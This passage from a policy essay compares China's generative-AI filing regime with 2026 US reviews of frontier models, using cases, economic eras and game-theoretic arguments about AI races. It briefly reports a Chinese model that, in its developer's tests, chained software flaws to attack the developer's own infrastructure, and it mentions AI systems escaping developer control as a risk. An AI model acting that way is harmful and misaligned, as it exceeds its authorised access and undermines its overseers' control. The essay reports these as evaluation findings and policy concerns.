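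The ban on tutoring was more drastic. In July 2021 the government barred companies from teaching school subjects for profit, to ease the burden on pupils and their parents. Singer and Sheehan cite tutoring as their example of the government "decimating industries worth tens of billions of dollars". Yu Minhong, the founder of New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies, wrote in January 2022 that it had dismissed 60,000 people and lost 80% of its revenue and 90% of its market value.

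A few months' delay to a chatbot looks minor next to these cases, which show how much the Chinese state is willing to hurt its own companies and investors. But no foreign rival stood to gain much from either measure. Closing a Chinese tutoring company doesn't make the United States stronger, and game studios could still release their games abroad during a freeze. The cases therefore don't show whether Beijing would let another country get ahead in a technology it considers vital.

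### Whose purpose did the wait serve?

The third premise depends on what counts as a public purpose. The filing qualifies if any purpose other than a company's profit counts. If the purpose has to benefit the public, most of the political testing does not qualify, because it protects the Communist Party's control of information. The tests also cover privacy, discrimination and obscenity, which many citizens would want a regulator to check.

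Sheehan writes that China's early AI rules were meant to keep the technology from disrupting censorship, and that over the past two years officials have also taken up labelling, psychological harm and job losses. These newer concerns are closer to ordinary public purposes, but they came too late to be the reason the government kept Ernie Bot closed in 2023. Not every delay served the same purpose, and Apple's may have had more to do with trade.

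The party received most of the benefit of political control, while companies lost revenue and users went without a product, so the government did not sacrifice much by accepting delays. The party did bear some of the harm, though. Angela Huyue Zhang describes it as drawing its legitimacy from economic growth and nationalism as well as social stability, so a rule that crippled Chinese AI would have hurt the party too. This may be why it made concessions on training but not on political answers.

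### Does Beijing tighten when it feels strong?

If officials weigh control against growth, their choice should change with circumstances. Singer and Sheehan theorize that Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and the economy is doing well, and loosen it when they feel behind and need growth. Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four eras.

| Era | How leaders saw Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
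|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Go, 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | National AI plan, heavy investment, few rules |
| Crackdown, 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States or ahead in some fields | Growth of 2.3% in 2020, then 8.4% in 2021 | Rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis; a $2.8 billion fine for Alibaba; the tutoring ban |
| Catch-Up, late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 and 5.4% in 2023 | Softened Interim Measures; a larger role for the economic planners |
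| Crossroads, since early 2025 | Near the frontier, after DeepSeek R1 | Weak demand; venture investment in AI start-ups down almost half in early 2025 | New labelling rules and closer supervision of DeepSeek, alongside a campaign to spread AI through the economy |

The theory explains the policy shift in 2023 well. The CAC's April draft followed the habits of the Crackdown era, and the government softened it after other ministries and companies argued for growth.

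The other eras fit less neatly. Between 2017 and 2020 the economy was growing well, but officials thought China was behind in AI and chose loose rules. This suggests that technological confidence matters more than growth, though there may just have been little to regulate yet, since Singer and Sheehan note that the technology was new. The filing requirement, with its tests before launch, is also hard to explain because it came out of the Catch-Up era. Even when Beijing felt weakest, it imposed stricter requirements on chatbots than it had on any recommendation algorithm. The cycle describes how officials' demands change from year to year, but over the whole period those demands have grown.

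Singer and Sheehan suggest another reason for the easing. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden answer about Taiwan does far less damage than a social media post that millions of people share. If officials learned this from experience, they could keep relaxing the tests regardless of how confident they felt.

The theory has been hard to test since 2025 because its two causes have diverged. Chinese AI looked strong after DeepSeek's success, while the economy looked weak. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, describe a "vicious cycle" of weak demand, overcapacity and deflation. But the economy grew 4.5% in the third quarter of 2026, helped by technology exports, according to a headline in China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). The evidence on technology is also mixed, since Sheehan thinks American companies have regained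 some of their advantage in the past year.

Officials have tightened some controls while loosening others. Some of DeepSeek's employees reportedly had to surrender their passports in 2025, and provincial authorities screened investors before they could meet the company's managers. China Briefing reports stricter enforcement in 2026 and new rules for particular sectors. *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, describes a move from developing the technology towards "comprehensive regulation". But Beijing's average filing time fell from four months to two, and the government promised automatic permits for most open-source releases.

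Singer and Sheehan were right that this period would be difficult to predict, but a mixture of both outcomes is weak evidence for a theory that would fit either one. The record since 2025 makes more sense if the government chooses the number of rules and the length of the wait separately. It now regulates more uses of AI than it did in 2023 and makes each company wait less.

### Zhang's account: rules that help industry

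Angela Zhang doubts that the rules were meant to restrain the industry much. She sees them mainly as a signal of the leadership's wishes, which officials follow because they owe their careers to their superiors.

Leaving a practice out of a law can also signal tolerance. For two decades, Chinese internet companies raised foreign money through offshore structures of doubtful legality. A 2015 draft law would have restricted these structures, but the final 2019 law did not mention them, and investors concluded that the government would tolerate them. Developers could have drawn a similar conclusion from the Interim Measures, which do not mention publishing model weights.

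The Chinese government also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and is one of their main customers. Zhang infers that it is not strongly committed to regulating them strictly. She calls the result a "bifurcated approach", with strict control of information and industry-friendly rules for everything else. Sheehan calls the same rules burdensome, but he and Zhang disagree much less than they appear to, because he is describing the tests for forbidden content and she is describing how little else the state demands.

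Much that has happened since 2024 fits her account. The automatic permits and shorter filing times helped companies without allowing any new political content. The courts have been lenient too. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports that under an opinion of the Supreme People's Court, the provider of a generative AI service is liable for harm only if it is at fault. According to an official commentary, developers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous, and the standard is stricter for robots.

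Two of her claims have held up less well. She wrote that the measures and similar local laws offered the Chinese public "little protective value", but later rules on labelling and on companion chatbots do protect users. She also expected China's leniency to give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones, because both the United States and the European Union seemed to be moving towards stricter rules. The American government has since explicitly declined to require licences for new models, so the advantage over American companies was smaller than she expected.

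Zhang does not expect the leniency to last. According to The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech*, she sees Chinese technology policy going from relaxed to suddenly strict and then back to relaxed. Alibaba and Tencent grew freely until the antitrust penalties that began in 2020. In *Let a Thousand AI Regimes Bloom* (2025), she still called the Chinese system business-friendly and volatile. By December 2026, AI companies had not faced a crackdown on that scale.

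If China took a clear lead in AI, Singer and Sheehan's theory of cycles would predict tighter control, at least in a healthy economy. Zhang's reasoning implies instead that the state would stay lenient as long as it had so much invested, unless some harm became too obvious to ignore.

### Competition or profit?

Whether the argument's conclusion follows depends on why countries race. One explanation is competition that no single participant can leave. Suppose two countries can each pause for six months of safety tests or carry on. Each gets 3 if both pause and 1 if both carry on. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each country does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, so both carry on and get 1, although both would have preferred the joint pause.

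In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, summarises the fear behind this reasoning as "if we slow down, China won't" and dismisses it as a misunderstanding. The numbers above are based on the assumption that winning alone is worth more than pausing together. If the winner might lose control of its own system, winning alone could be worth less than the 3 assigned to pausing together, and a country that trusted its rival to pause would pause too.

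The other account is that companies race for profit. They want customers and investment, and they talk about a foreign rival because doing so helps them win government money and avoid regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Palantir and Scale AI, two American suppliers of military AI, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. In the same period, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale AI won a $249 million deal. This shows that some companies gained from talk of a race, but a race might have happened without them.

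China is a useful case for comparing the two accounts because its government can make all domestic competitors wait, while no government can impose the same delay across countries. The filing requirement meant that no Chinese company could open to the public early and take the others' customers. Baidu lost its head start, but it did not lose the market to a rival that had ignored the rules.

If competition drives the race, a state should be strict where foreigners can't benefit from its restraint and lenient where they can. China roughly fits this pattern, since it requires approval for chatbots offered to the mainland public but not for training models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's Mythos alarmed Chinese officials, they looked for ways to keep Chinese technology at home. There is no sign that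 they considered slowing its development.

If company profit drives the race, a state that can overrule its companies should find it much easier to slow down. The tutoring ban shows that Beijing can disregard enormous private losses, yet Beijing has not slowed the training of frontier models. This counts against the simple claim that company profit drives the race. The claim is more plausible if the state shares the companies' interest, as Zhang's description of the government as investor and customer implies. The two policies are also hard to compare because Beijing banned tutoring in a year of 8.4% growth and softened its AI rules in a slump, when it needed profitable companies more.

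A third possibility is that officials did not think frontier AI was dangerous enough to slow down. A major state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority. If so, both earlier accounts remain untested, because a government that sees little danger has no reason to pause, whatever its rivals or its companies want.

### Would restraint extend to shared risks?

Even a government that took the danger of uncontrollable AI seriously would have less reason to act alone against that shared risk than against forbidden speech. Suppose China loses 2 by delaying a model, and keeping chatbots from spreading forbidden ideas is worth 5 to the party. The delay is worthwhile whatever the United States does, because the party gets the whole 5. Now suppose that removing the danger of uncontrollable AI is also worth 5, but a Chinese delay removes only a fifth of it because American models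 are still advancing. China now gains 1 and loses 2 by delaying. If both countries delayed and removed the danger together, each would gain 5 and lose 2.

The government in this example cares equally about both problems but restrains itself over only one. The conclusion that states can restrain a race when they care enough is therefore incomplete, because they also need some assurance that their rival will slow down. The filing regime gives no evidence on how to get that assurance, because the CAC never needed American cooperation to keep a Chinese chatbot closed to the public.

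The state doesn't need that assurance to act on some dangers. If a Chinese model helped criminals attack Chinese banks, or a Chinese system escaped its developer's control, the party would be among the first to suffer. It could protect itself by delaying Chinese models, without any agreement. Zhang expects the government to respond decisively once such a risk is "clear and present", because a disaster would damage its legitimacy. She worries that officials may recognise the danger too late. The most serious risks of AI remain uncertain until something goes wrong, unlike a forbidden answer, which a tester can see on the screen.

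Chinese companies have recently held back model capabilities for security reasons. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that the start-up MiniMax limited some capabilities of its new 2.7-trillion-parameter model M4 before releasing it to the public. In the company's tests, the model had broken published cryptographic schemes, found serious flaws in widely used software and chained flaws together to attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. MiniMax will offer the restricted capabilities to a few Chinese research institutions.

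The company made this decision, and there is no sign that the filing required it. But the report appeared in Global Times, a state newspaper, under a subheading about the responsibility of Chinese companies. If Zhang is right about signals, other developers will have noticed the approval. The choice of recipients also suits a government competing in AI, since it keeps the most dangerous abilities away from criminals and foreign rivals while Chinese researchers can still use them.

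### The American reviews of 2026

The United States offers a closer test, because in 2026 its government held back frontier models over the risk of cyberattacks. The government was reluctant at first, and in May President Trump cancelled an order that would have set up voluntary government testing 90 days before a release. According to Sheehan, Trump said the country was leading China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". Two weeks later he signed a version that shortened the period to 30 days.

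The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* lets developers give the government access to a model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough at cyberattacks to qualify. The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the US government used a different power to impose export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, fearing that hostile users could get around their safeguards. The controls applied to foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company suspended access for everyone (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, according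 to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

Officials also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with the government approving access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). By July the administration was deciding which companies could use both developers' most advanced models. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but sources who spoke to CNBC disagreed (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*).

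| | Chinese filing | American review in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Generative AI services for the mainland public | The most capable models |
| Main concern | Forbidden content | Cyberattacks |
| Legal force | Compulsory in practice | Officially voluntary, but backed by export controls in June |
| Typical or known delay | About two months in Beijing | Up to 30 days under the order; 18 days of export controls on Anthropic's models |
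| Published rules | Measures and test standards | The order; the testing framework was still unpublished in September |
| Open weights | Outside the filing on an ordinary reading | Reportedly exempt if an American company made them |

The entries on the unpublished framework and on open weights come from CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* and Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026).

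The American case supports the argument's conclusion better than the Chinese one does. The US government feared losing its lead but still took the country's most powerful models offline over a danger that other countries share. However, it held them back for less than three weeks and did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. It had also aimed the ban at foreigners, so the restraint was partly an attempt to keep an advantage over rivals.
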